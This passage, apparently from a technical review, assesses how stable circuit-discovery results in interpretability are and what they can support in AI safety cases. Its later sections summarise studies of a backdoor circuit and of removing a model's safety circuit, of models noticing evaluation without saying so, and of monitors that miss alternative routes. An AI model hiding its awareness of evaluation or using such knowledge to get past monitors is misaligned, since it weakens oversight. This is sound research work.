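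*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the entry's results on prompts that the competitors never saw. It lists the entry under all three of its techniques (the filter, the programming step and the minimum share of positive edges). Compared with ordinary EAP-IG, CPR was higher in seven of nine cases. CMD was better in three, equal in three and worse in three, including Llama 3.1 8B on multiple choice, where the entry scored 0.45 and EAP-IG scored 0.14. Arad and colleagues suggest that dropping inconsistent edges may have a regularising effect, keeping the circuit from fitting quirks of the training prompts. The results can't test this because they don't separate the filter's effect from those of the other two techniques. Arad and Belinkov were also on the team that made the entry.

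Even a gain on both scores wouldn't guarantee a better circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of same-size circuits found by the same method. In one set of EAP-IG pairs, a faithfulness test based on KL divergence rated the worse circuit as more faithful 24.4% of the time with patching, and 46.2% when mean values replaced the missing activations.

### Varying the pruning instead of the prompts

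*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) counts how often edges are kept under different settings. The method starts from an attribution graph, which maps how a model produced one token on one prompt. The graph's nodes are the input tokens, possible outputs, error terms and learned features. Here, the features come from cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to several later MLP blocks. Each edge's weight measures the direct effect of one node on another.

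The full graph is too large to read, so analysts prune it with two thresholds. A setting of (0.8, 0.98) keeps the most influential nodes that together account for 80% of the total influence, then the most influential edges that together account for 98%. CIRCUS prunes one graph under several settings, and each edge's score $s(e)$ is the fraction of those settings under which the edge is kept.

Parekh sorts the edges into three tiers. Core edges survive every setting and make up the consensus circuit, contingent edges survive at least half of the settings but not all, and the rest count as noise. In one example with three settings, 2.5% of the edges that survived at least one setting were core (625 edges), and 73% were noise. Reporting only the core would have left out the roughly 6,200 contingent edges, which carried 45% of the total influence.

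The settings must not be nested, or the consensus will be the same as the result of the strictest setting alone. For example, if a strict setting keeps the edges {A}, a looser one {A, B} and the loosest {A, B, C}, the consensus is {A}. The scores of 100%, 67% and 33% only reflect the order in which the edges drop out. With the settings (0.6, 0.95), (0.8, 0.98) and (0.9, 0.99), Parekh found that the consensus equalled a single pruned graph on all 50 prompts for Gemma-2 2B.

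To avoid this, CIRCUS raises the node threshold as it lowers the edge threshold. The setting (0.6, 0.99) keeps few nodes but most of the edges between them, while (0.9, 0.95) keeps more nodes but fewer of their edges, so neither graph has to contain the other. With nine such settings, pairs of pruned graphs had a mean Jaccard index of 0.33, and the consensus matched a single graph on only 8 of the 50 prompts.

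The most recent summary of *CIRCUS* reports that the consensus is 28 times smaller than the union of all the pruned graphs and retains 86% of the full graph's influence. On 94% of prompts for Gemma and 95% for Llama 3.2 1B, it retained more than a set of edges of the same size ranked by influence. This comparison is less impressive than it looks because influence retained is the share of the total absolute edge weight, so the best set of a given size is the edges with the largest weights. The consensus can therefore retain more only if the ranking uses some other quantity. The consensus also beat randomly chosen edges on only 37 of Gemma's 50 prompts, which is puzzling because a random twenty-eighth of the union should hold only about a twenty-eighth of its influence.

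### What a frequency over settings leaves out

The score $s(e)$ depends on which settings the analyst lists. An edge that survives three of nine settings counts as noise. If the analyst adds six lenient settings and the edge survives all of them, it has survived nine of fifteen and counts as contingent, although the model and the graph haven't changed. The settings aren't random draws from a population, so $s(e)$ doesn't estimate the probability that another analyst would keep the edge, and the error bounds from stability selection don't apply. Parekh acknowledges both points.

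The score also doesn't measure variation between prompts or between feature dictionaries, because CIRCUS holds both fixed. An edge could score 100% and still disappear when the analyst rewords the prompt or retrains the transcoder.

Bootstrapping the settings doesn't fill this gap. In Parekh's example, 180 edges survived all 25 settings in the grid, and the bootstrap interval for the size of the consensus ran from 180 to 265. The interval can't extend below the observed size because a bootstrap sample usually omits some settings and can't add new ones, so its consensus is never smaller than the original. A differently chosen 26th setting could easily reduce the consensus below 180.

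### Does patching confirm the consensus?

Parekh tested the consensus on the model itself, using 20 prompts. For each prompt, Parekh replaced the activations of the consensus nodes with those from a prompt with a different answer, then measured how far the output moved towards that answer.

| Nodes patched | Mean shift in the logit |
|---|---|
| All nodes in the union | 34.2 |
| Consensus nodes | 19.4 |
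| Random nodes, same number | 6.8 |
| Nodes matched on influence, same number | 1.6 |

The consensus nodes clearly did more than either control group. The difference from the matched nodes was 17.8 (95% interval 10.8 to 23.1). The matched nodes should have been the harder comparison, but they did worse than nodes picked at random. The influence score seems to be a poor measure of how much a node matters in this test, so matching on influence may not make the groups comparable.

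There is a more basic reason to doubt that the result is evidence for stability. Parekh's summary lists the experiment under three settings, and the paper's three-setting family is nested. If the test used that family, the consensus nodes were just the ones that survived the strictest pruning. The test would then show that a strictly pruned graph contains important nodes, but not that agreement between settings adds anything.

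Other tests gave smaller differences. In another version of the paper, removing the consensus nodes lowered the right answer's logit by 22.2 on average, compared with 20.1 for random nodes and 16.1 for matched ones. When each run was first damaged with activations from another prompt, patching the consensus nodes restored 7.3, compared with 3.5 for random nodes and 0.4 for matched ones, but the consensus nodes did better than random nodes on only 12 of the 20 prompts. That version also reports the 19.4, 6.8 and 1.6 but describes the experiment differently, saying that patching repaired a damaged run instead of importing another prompt's answer. Until someone repeats the test, the exact figures deserve less weight than the direction of the difference.

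### Repeated searches in vision models

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, provide better evidence about how often edges recur, because they repeated the whole search on different samples. They studied ViT-B, which sorts images into categories, and OpenCLIP, which matches images with text. Both are vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens.

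Their method, Vi-CD, adapts ACDC to images. An image-editing program makes the corrupted version of each photograph, for example by cutting out a zebra and filling the hole with plausible background. Vi-CD scores each deletion by the change in the logit of the correct category, whereas ACDC uses KL divergence. All the heads in a layer share one input node to reduce the number of edges, but each head keeps its own outgoing edges. Żukowska and colleagues set the threshold separately for each category so that the circuit kept more than 80% of the model's performance. In ViT-B, circuits with under 10% of the edges classified images almost perfectly.

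For each of ten categories, they ran the search 20 times on different samples of 128 images. They pooled the inclusion frequencies and found that 34.5% of edges appeared in at least 90% of the runs for a category. This is presumably a percentage of the edges that appeared in at least one circuit, since each ViT-B circuit contains less than a tenth of the full list of edges. Two circuits for the same category typically had a Jaccard index between 0.6 and 0.8.

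Żukowska and colleagues also divided the edges into stable (above 90%), borderline (50–90%) and unstable (below 50%). In both models, edges that start at an attention head were much less stable than the others, and most were unstable. One possible reason, which they don't test, is that ViT-B has twelve heads in each layer but only one MLP block, so an individual head may contribute less and be easier to replace.

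With only 20 runs, the boundaries between the tiers are rough. An edge with an 80% chance of selection would count towards the 34.5% about 21% of the time.

Circuits were also more stable when each search used more images. Żukowska and colleagues repeated the experiment with samples of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 images, and the average Jaccard index rose at every step. They interpret the disagreement that remains at 128 as redundancy in the model, where several overlapping circuits can recognise the same category. Some of it may be, but the index was still rising, which suggests that some of the disagreement is sampling noise. Larger samples from one category also share more images by chance. ImageNet, the source of the photographs, has at most 1,300 training images per category, so two random samples of 128 would share about a tenth of their images. Running the search on non-overlapping samples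 of 500 images would show how much disagreement remains.

### Are stable edges more important?

Each of the three studies leaves out sources of instability that another one covers.

| Study | What changes between runs | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Bootstrap sample of prompts | Original prompts, scoring method, model |
| Parekh | Pruning thresholds | Prompt, edge weights, feature dictionary, model |
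| Żukowska and colleagues | Sample of images | Search method, threshold for each category, model |

An edge that is stable in one row may be unstable in another. For example, Vi-CD could always keep some of the edges in Żukowska and colleagues' frequencies only because it tests them after their substitutes.

None of the studies shows that stable edges matter more than unstable edges with the same score. Nikankin and colleagues measured the performance of whole circuits, as did Żukowska and colleagues, who used circuits to defend OpenCLIP against misleading words written on images. When they suppressed the activity associated with the words along the circuit's edges, the success rate of attacks with large text fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on normal images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Suppressing it along random edges worked much less well. This is good evidence that the attacks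 work through these circuits, but Żukowska and colleagues didn't compare stable edges with unstable ones.

Parekh comes closest to answering this question, reporting a correlation of 0.29 between an edge's stability and the effect of removing it. But the test removed edges from the attribution graph and recalculated the influence without changing the model. Each pruning setting keeps the more influential edges, so some correlation is almost guaranteed. For the same reason, it isn't surprising that edges that survived all 25 settings had about 70 times the average influence of edges that survived only one.

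There is a good statistical reason to expect stability across prompts to carry extra information. Suppose true effects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, and two edges both score 0.05. One score has a standard error of 0.01 and the other 0.03. If the effects and errors follow normal distributions, the expected true effect is

$$0.05 \times \frac{0.02^2}{0.02^2 + 0.01^2} = 0.040$$

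for the precise score but only 0.015 for the noisy one, because more of the noisy score is probably luck. This may be why plain majority voting over 1,000 subsampled searches already improved on a single search in *Certified Circuits* (2026), before that method added its guarantees. The argument doesn't carry over to CIRCUS, where all the settings prune the same weights and so share the same errors.

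An analyst could test whether inclusion frequency adds information beyond the average score by pairing edges with similar scores but different frequencies, then patching each edge on fresh prompts. It does if the more frequently included edge in each pair usually has the larger effect. The analyst should patch edges that are close substitutes together.

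## Can a circuit's stability be guaranteed?

An inclusion frequency describes the searches that an analyst ran. *Certified Circuits* uses the same kind of count to cover datasets the analyst never tried, by proving that if a component wins the vote by a large enough margin, a few edits to the dataset can't reverse the result. The underlying bound is sound, but it guarantees less than the paper claims.

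### In, out or undecided

The method works with any discovery algorithm. It starts from a set of examples of one behaviour, such as 50 photographs of crocodiles:

1. Delete each example with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, independently of the others.
2. Run the discovery algorithm on the examples that remain.
3. Repeat, usually 1,000 times, and count how often each component enters the circuit.
4. Label a component "in" if its inclusion probability is above a threshold $\tau$, "out" if its exclusion probability is above $\tau$, and "undecided" otherwise.

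The third label, abstention, comes from *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* by Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), who wanted guarantees for models that label every pixel of an image. A single ambiguous pixel could spoil the guarantee for the whole image, so they let the model decline to label such pixels.

A component can be undecided because the search selects it inconsistently, or because there were too few runs to show that the search treats it consistently. The certified circuit keeps only the "in" components, so it leaves out the undecided ones as well as the "out" ones.

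### How far an edit can move the vote

An edit adds, removes or replaces one example. It can't affect a run in which the changed example is missing, and random deletion makes such runs common.

Suppose someone replaces $r$ examples in the dataset $D$ to get $D'$. Imagine running the search on both, with the same coin tosses deciding which examples to delete, so that an old example and its replacement always stay or go together. With probability $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$, all $r$ changed examples go. The two searches then see identical data and return the same circuit. They can disagree only in the other runs, so a component's inclusion probability $P$ can't move by more than the share of those runs:

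$$|P(D') - P(D)| \le 1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$$

The same limit holds for additions and removals. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) proved it in a different way for a malware detector that votes on many copies of a program file, each with random bytes deleted.

If a component starts above $\tau$, it stays above one half as long as $\tau - (1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}) \ge \tfrac12$, which means $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r} \ge 1.5 - \tau$. Taking logarithms (and reversing the inequality, because $\log p_{\text{del}}$ is negative) gives the certified radius, the largest number of edits that the guarantee covers:

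$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

The main vision experiments used $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$. The ratio is $0.598/0.511 = 1.17$, which rounds down to one edit. To cover more edits, the analyst has to delete more of the data in each run:

| Edits covered at $\tau = 0.95$ | Lowest $p_{\text{del}}$ | Data left per run | Examples left, out of 50 | Examples left, out of 1,000 |
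|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 45% | 22.5 | 450 |
| 5 | 0.887 | 11% | 5.6 | 113 |
| 11 | 0.947 | 5% | 2.6 | 53 |
| 59 | 0.990 | 1% | 0.5 | 10 |

Heavy deletion is less of a problem for malware. Huang and colleagues deleted 99.5% of each file, but that still leaves about 1,250 bytes of a 250-kilobyte program.

For large datasets, the share of examples that may change is roughly 0.6 divided by the average number of examples in a run. If a search needs about 20 prompts to give a sensible circuit, the guarantee can cover changes to only about 3% of the prompts, however many the analyst collects. Even a unanimous vote raises this only to about 3.5%. Within that limit the guarantee is strong, since the new examples can be anything, including mislabelled or malicious ones. But it doesn't cover a fresh sample of ordinary prompts, because that replaces the whole dataset.

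### Does the certified circuit stay the same?

*Certified Circuits* states in its lay summary that the circuit "will not change under a bounded number of dataset edits", and its theorem likewise states that every component labelled "in" or "out" keeps its label. But the proof shows only that the component's inclusion probability stays on the same side of one half. With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, one edit can lower an inclusion probability from just above 0.95 to 0.55. The majority vote still favours including the component, but its label changes to "undecided" and it drops out of the certified circuit.

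For example, suppose the search selects a component unless the data include one misleading photograph. If the original dataset doesn't contain that photograph, the component's inclusion probability is 100%. If someone then replaces another photograph with the misleading one, only the 60% of runs that delete the misleading photograph still select the component, so its label changes from "in" to "undecided". Reversing the edit would add the component to the certified circuit again. Fischer and colleagues' theorem has the same gap, because its proof relies on an earlier result that protects only the most likely label.

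The proof does support a weaker claim about the majority circuit, which contains every component with an inclusion probability above one half. For any dataset within $r$ edits of the original, the majority circuit contains every component labelled "in" and none labelled "out", but undecided components can enter or leave. This claim is about the vote over many reduced datasets, so a single ordinary search on the edited dataset could still return a different circuit.

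The certified circuit varies slightly even without any edits. When *Certified Circuits* repeated the whole procedure 40 times on the same images with different random deletions, the mean Jaccard index between the resulting circuits was 0.973. Some components are presumably so close to the threshold that they are included in one repetition and undecided in another.

### What the 99.9% confidence covers

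The true inclusion probability is unknown, so the analyst has to estimate it from a finite number of runs. The analyst uses a first batch of runs to choose a label for each component and a second batch to test that label. The stated confidence is 99.9%.

The paper's proof gives the confidence for each component separately and makes a correction for all of them optional. But its algorithm includes the correction, dividing the permitted 0.1% error rate by the number of components. If the experiments followed the algorithm, there is at most a 0.1% chance that any component is mislabeled.

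The correction only slightly increases the number of votes required. For a network with 3,840 components and $\tau = 0.95$, a component needs 982 votes out of 1,000 to get a label, compared with 971 if each is tested separately. However, the 99.9% accounts only for the randomness of the deletions. It isn't the probability that the component matters, or that another dataset would give the same answer.

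### Accuracy, size and cost

The main vision test used ResNet-101, an image classifier, with its 3,840 feature channels as the components. For each of 100 categories, *Certified Circuits* found a circuit from 50 images, set all other channels to zero, and measured how often the circuit predicted the right category. The ordinary method kept the highest-scoring channels in each layer. The table shows the best accuracy across circuit sizes, with the share of channels kept in brackets.

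| Test images | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The images used for discovery | 0.78 | 0.83 (70%) | 0.95 (34%) |
| Blurred images | 0.57 | 0.72 (70%) | 0.92 (42%) |
| Unusual settings and poses | 0.20 | 0.73 (40%) | 0.93 (27%) |
| Photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 0.07 | 0.60 (40%) | 0.94 (34%) |

The certified circuits are smaller and score higher, but they probably don't describe the model better. A faithful circuit should reproduce the model's mistakes, and a circuit that is right 94% of the time where the model is right 7% of the time doesn't. Each circuit is also tested only on images from its own category, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%. In an earlier version of the paper, certified circuits were only 1% accurate on images from other categories, compared with 67% for ordinary circuits. The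 paper interprets this as a sign that the circuits are specific to their category, but we would also expect it if they named their own category almost every time. Counting how often the crocodile circuit answers "crocodile" for images from other categories would settle the question.

The improvement was much smaller in a vision transformer, where the best accuracies of the two kinds of circuit differed by at most about two percentage points. On three tasks in GPT-2 small, certified circuits matched the accuracy of EAP-IG circuits with 58%, 38% and 75% fewer edges. These tests used held-out prompts, which makes them more convincing. But the experiments covered nine combinations of $\tau$ and $p_{\text{del}}$, and at least some of the reported comparisons use the most accurate combination, with ties going to the smallest circuit. Part of the reduction in edges may therefore come from selecting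 among nine combinations.

Some of the gain in compactness and accuracy comes from voting, even without certification, and the rest comes from the stricter threshold, not from the proof. An analyst who kept every component above 95% without knowing the theorem would get almost the same circuit.

The largest radius reported for GPT-2, 59 edits, is also less impressive than it sounds, because it requires deleting 99% of a dataset of only 100 prompts, which leaves about 37% of runs with no prompts. The guarantee requires at least 55% of runs to contain none of the 59 changed prompts, and most of the runs that meet this condition are empty. If the program keeps the empty runs, a component can pass the threshold only if the search selects it without any data. If the program redraws them, the share of runs with none of the changed prompts falls to about 29%, and the guarantee no longer holds. In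 the vision test, which had 1,000 images per category, each run still had about ten images at this radius, and certified circuits outperformed ordinary ones.

*Certified Circuits* also repeated the search on the shifted images. Certified circuits generally had a higher median overlap with their original channels than ordinary circuits did. This is useful evidence because replacing every image goes far beyond the one edit that the guarantee covers. The exception was a set of images of objects outside the model's categories, where overlap varied widely for both methods.

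The running time depends on the discovery algorithm. On ResNet-101, 1,000 separate searches took 1,007 seconds, or about one second each, but storing each image's scores and averaging them in different combinations took only 2.4 seconds in total. This shortcut should also work for EAP-IG, whose scores are averages over prompts. It doesn't work for ACDC, where each test depends on earlier deletions, so the analyst would have to run all 1,000 searches in full.

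### Proving that a circuit matches the model

A circuit can win every vote and still be a poor account of the model. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove that a particular circuit gives nearly the same output as the full network. They connect the circuit and the network to the same input $z$, then use a verifier, a program that proves limits on what a network can output, to check that

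$$\lVert f_{\text{circuit}}(z) - f_{\text{network}}(z) \rVert \le \delta$$

for every input within a small distance of a given image. Testing sample images can't establish this, because there are infinitely many inputs in that region.

Hadad and colleagues also use the check to find circuits, removing one component at a time and restoring it if the proof fails. They tested this on four small image networks, with 100 circuits for each. Among circuits found by testing sample images, between 9.5% and 46.5% matched the network throughout the region, depending on the network. All the circuits found with the verifier matched it throughout the region, as the method requires, and they were only slightly larger. Each took between 3 and 50 minutes to find, compared with less than a second when testing sample images.

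A second kind of proof shows that the circuit's output stays close to the network's when the removed components take any combination of values they could have on inputs in a chosen region. Only 33–63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation passed this test. The proof makes the choice of ablation less arbitrary, but the analyst still has to choose the region. Current verifiers can't do this for large language models.

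Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers a guarantee that takes less computation and works for GPT-2 small. The guarantee is a confidence interval for a circuit's average score over a stated population of prompts and interventions. With scores between 0 and 1, 738 random tests are enough to estimate the average to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, if the analyst fixes that number in advance. Asiaee also gives intervals that remain valid if the analyst keeps checking the results and stops when they look good. A circuit with a high average score can still fail in rare cases, which the verifier would find if they occurred in the region it checks.

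| Guarantee | What can vary | What the guarantee limits |
|---|---|---|
| *Certified Circuits* | Up to $r$ examples used for discovery | Whether a component can lose its majority |
| Hadad and colleagues | Any input, or any replacement values, in a chosen region | The gap between the circuit's output and the network's |
| Asiaee | Random tests from a stated population | The error in the circuit's average score |

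### Certificates for different circuits

None of these guarantees rules out other circuits. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six components whose outputs the network combines by XOR. The result always equals $x_2$. The first component outputs $x_2$, so it is a perfect circuit on its own. The second and fourth output $x_1$ and $x_1$ XOR $x_2$, which combine to give $x_2$, so together they are another. The two circuits share no components, yet both match the network on every input.

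Search order can also produce conflicting certificates. In the earlier toy network, where either edge A or edge B is enough, every ACDC run that tests A first selects B, so the method labels B "in" and A "out", whatever the prompts. The reverse order gives the opposite labels, and the proof covers both sets of labels. If the analyst draws a new order at random for each run, each edge gets about half the votes and the method labels both "undecided". The guarantee still holds, because the imagined pair of runs can share the random order as well as the coin tosses.

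Changing the analyst's settings has a similar effect, since each combination of score, ablation and circuit size defines a different search with its own certificate. New types of prompt are a problem for all three methods. Rewriting a dataset in a new template changes far more than 3% of it, and the reworded prompts may lie outside the region a verifier checked or the population Asiaee's interval describes.

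## What can a stable component support in a safety argument?

A safety argument explains why an AI system is acceptably safe for a particular use and supports each step with evidence. Engineers call the complete document a safety case. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and the practice later spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings (*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). A safety case usually includes an assessment of how much confidence the evidence deserves.

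*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes three types of argument. An inability argument is that the system can't cause a given harm. A control argument is that it could, but safeguards will prevent it. A trustworthiness argument is that it could, but can be trusted not to. A circuit could support a control argument if the developer uses it to monitor a harmful behaviour, or a trustworthiness argument if it explains why the model refuses harmful requests. How much selection instability matters depends on what the components are meant to show.

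### Interpretability evidence in practice

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain neural networks fully by breaking them into components and describing how they interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team now gives more weight to research that could help safety work within about 18 months, such as monitoring a model's activations and finding the causes of specific incidents. The team made this change partly because a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey cites the system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team doesn't yet consider its monitoring tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

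Google DeepMind's team has made a similar change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift from reverse-engineering models to solving specific problems and measuring progress empirically. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said one influence was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being evaluated.

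Anthropic also used interpretability in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The descriptions pointed to cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such findings with other interpretability methods and by varying the prompts. Varying the prompts tests whether a finding recurs across data. Testing stability over seeds would require training a second pair of models and checking whether it describes the same activations the same way.

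These descriptions don't depend on a list of components, so an unstable circuit wouldn't undermine them directly, but they can still be unreliable in other ways. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), many techniques for monitoring AI systems are new, and their limits are poorly understood.

An argument that does cite particular components could make any of these claims:

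| Claim | Evidence it needs | What a high inclusion frequency adds |
|---|---|---|
| These components contribute to the behaviour | A causal effect that recurs on new prompts | A reason to expect the effect to recur |
| Watching or disabling these components covers the behaviour | Evidence that the behaviour has no other route | Very little |
| A measurement derived from these components tracks the behaviour | A stable reading that agrees with the behaviour | Very little, since the components can change while the reading stays the same |

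### Showing that components contribute

The first claim is the easiest to support. The analyst patches the components on prompts not used in the search and reports the effect size with a confidence interval. A low inclusion frequency doesn't refute the claim, because components that can substitute for each other split the selections between them. In that case, the analyst has to patch the substitutes jointly.

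Evidence of this kind is most useful for showing that a problem exists, so a contributing component can defeat a safety argument more easily than it can complete one. If patching a few attention heads reliably makes a model reveal information that it was hiding, the developer has learned something important, even if the search missed half of the circuit. A search that finds no such heads is much weaker evidence that the model is honest. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda as being optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little".

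### Showing that components cover the behaviour

A developer who monitors or disables a circuit assumes that the behaviour can't bypass it. Suppose a model produces a harmful behaviour through component A on 99% of the relevant prompts and through component B on the other 1%. A search that averages over prompts would select A every time and B almost never. A monitor on A would miss 10,000 of every million cases. If B can also take over when A is unavailable, disabling A might not reduce the behaviour.

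It is better to measure what the model still does after the components are removed. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) did this in *SafeSeek* for a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model produce an attacker's chosen output whenever the prompt contains a trigger. They learned masks over the model's parts and found a backdoor circuit containing 0.42% of those parts. Removing it cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 0.4% and preserved over 99% of the model's general performance. They also found a circuit responsible for the model's trained safety behavior, containing 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the neurons. Removing this circuit raised the success rate of attacks from 0.8% to 96.9%.

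The backdoor result is strong evidence for triggers like those in the experiment. But SafeSeek's mask training rewards the remaining network for behaving normally when the trigger is present, and the evaluation prompts resembled the training prompts. A different trigger might work through a different part of the network. If a developer tried 1,000 attacks of a new kind and all failed, the success rate for that kind would be below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but each further kind would need its own test.

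More varied interventions can reveal a second route. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example much like the earlier toy network. Nodes A and B each copy an input $X$, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Either node alone is a faithful circuit, but the two circuits' predictions differ once the analyst sets individual nodes by hand:

| Test | Full network | Circuit {A} | Circuit {B} | Circuit {A, B} |
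|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X = 1$, nothing set | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $X = 1$, A set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $X = 1$, B set to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both nodes predicts all three outputs. This comparison worked because the example has two known nodes. In a large network, where a route may be active only in some contexts, the analyst doesn't know in advance which interventions will separate the routes. So failing to find a second route is evidence for coverage only to the extent that the search would have found one if it existed.

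### A stable measurement from an unstable circuit

Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, use circuits to build steering vectors, which are directions that an analyst adds to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. One of their targets is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user has expressed. The method:

1. runs the model on sycophancy prompts and on contrast prompts, and records which sparse autoencoder features are active;
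2. links two features in neighbouring dictionary layers if both are active on the same prompt and their directions are similar enough;
3. keeps the 30 links that are most specific to the sycophancy prompts;
4. averages the directions of the linked features in each layer, which gives one steering vector per layer.

The links are the edges of this circuit, though they reflect shared activity and similar directions, not the results of patching. Saadatinia and colleagues built circuits for Gemma-2 2B from two random draws of prompts and compared them:

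| | Toxicity | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index of the edges | 0.765 | 0.579 |
| Jaccard index of the features | 0.861 | 0.622 |
| Cosine similarity of the steering vectors | 0.898 | 0.969 |
| Average reduction in the behaviour | 0.175 | 0.073 |

For sycophancy, the vectors were much more stable than the edges. An index of 0.622 means that circuits of equal size share about 77% of their features. If all the features pointed in unrelated directions, the cosine similarity would also be about 0.77. It was actually 0.969, which suggests that the features unique to one circuit pointed in much the same direction as those unique to the other. For toxicity, the shared features alone would give a similarity of about 0.93, so there is no sign of the same effect.

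Two draws give only one pair of circuits for each behaviour, and other comparisons in *CircuitSteer* were less favourable. Two redrawn circuits (apparently the same two) had an average edge overlap with the original prompts' circuit of only 0.43 for toxicity and 0.22 for sycophancy, and the vectors' similarity was 0.83 and 0.77 respectively. The redrawn circuits may have resembled each other more because their prompts came from the same fixed pools. Despite the lower overlap, the steering effect was about the same as with the original prompts.

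When Saadatinia and colleagues kept the sycophancy prompts but drew new contrast prompts from the same source, the vectors' similarity to the originals fell to 0.45, and the reduction in sycophancy shrank from 0.070 to 0.014. A developer who relied on the first two draws would have missed these declines.

A derived measurement also has to track the behavior the safety argument concerns. Saadatinia and colleagues measured sycophancy by the probability of the answer that agrees with the user. In at least two of the five examples with the largest reductions in this probability, the model gave the same answer before and after steering. If a safety argument concerns what the model tells users, the developer needs to measure the answers as well as the probabilities.

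### Results that are stable and wrong

Resampling can't detect an error that occurs in every run. Suppose an edge has a true effect of 0.08, the cut-off is 0.10, and the scoring method always adds 0.05 to this edge's score. With 100 prompts and a standard error of 0.03, the search wrongly selects the edge 84% of the time. With 900 prompts, the standard error falls to 0.01 and the search selects the edge 99.9% of the time, so more data makes the mistake more stable. Exact patching would expose the error if it comes from the approximation in the score.

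A confounded dataset, in which the behaviour always occurs together with something else, causes the same problem. In one test in *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia and colleagues contrasted multiple-choice sycophancy prompts with Wikipedia text, so anything specific to multiple-choice questions looked specific to sycophancy. The resulting circuit shared no edges with the original, and steering with it had no effect. A new sample of Wikipedia text would probably have led to many of the same irrelevant features, so a high inclusion frequency would not have guarded against this error.

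Testing a circuit on held-out prompts shows whether it merely fits quirks of the original sample, but can miss a confound that the held-out prompts share. In the Wikipedia example, features that respond to multiple-choice formatting would separate new sycophancy questions from new Wikipedia passages almost perfectly. Testing whether steering changed the behaviour revealed the mistake, and comparing multiple-choice questions with and without a user's opinion would also reveal it.

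*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- the estimate varies with the seed, data or settings;
- no explanation of the permitted kind fits the network well;
- several incompatible explanations fit equally well;
- the method measures something other than what the claim is about.

Resampling mainly measures the first, and it reveals competing explanations only if the search switches between them. The Wikipedia circuit is an example of the last failure, because the method measured formatting but the claim was about sycophancy.

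### Testing a circuit that someone has already found

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed formal tests of whether a given circuit does what its discoverers say. Three of them are strict:

- In the equivalence test, the analyst counts how often the circuit scores higher on the task than the full model. A circuit passes if the data are consistent with a rate near one half. Shi and colleagues allowed a tolerance of 0.1, so anything from 40% to 60% was acceptable.
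- In the independence test, the analyst removes the circuit and compares the remaining network's scores with the full model's. If the circuit did all the work, the two sets of scores should be statistically unrelated.
- In the minimality test, the analyst adds a random path to the circuit and measures the effect of removing one of the new edges. Repeating this shows how much a presumably useless edge matters. The circuit fails if any of its own edges matters no more than that.

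The tests covered two circuits that researchers had built into models by hand and four they had found in trained transformers. The built-in circuits behaved as expected. The discovered circuits did not fully meet the ideal, although the circuit for continuing repeated text passed two of the three tests and the docstring circuit passed the minimality test. In two of the discovered circuits, removing 20% of the edges made little difference.

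Passing the equivalence test can be weak evidence that a circuit matches the model. The test uses only the direction of each difference, so a circuit that scores far too high on half of the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass. Passing also means only that the test didn't detect a difference, which is likely when there are few prompts. For example, a circuit that beats the model on 300 of 1,000 prompts fails decisively, but one that beats it on 3 of 10 passes, because a circuit with a true win rate of 40% would win three or fewer 38% of the time.

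The minimality test handles redundancy poorly, because two edges that can replace each other both look unnecessary even though the circuit needs one of them. The independence test is the most relevant to coverage because it checks for traces of the behaviour outside the circuit, but it covers only the prompts and the type of ablation that the analyst chose.

Shi and colleagues also proposed two more lenient tests, which compare a circuit with random circuits from the same model. The sufficiency test checks whether the circuit is more faithful than, say, 90% of random circuits of the same size. The analyst can make this test harder by using larger random circuits. The partial necessity test checks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit usually does. The discovered circuits were far from random, but that doesn't make them complete.

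None of these tests measures selection instability, because the analyst starts with one fixed circuit.

### Would the method find a circuit in a random network?

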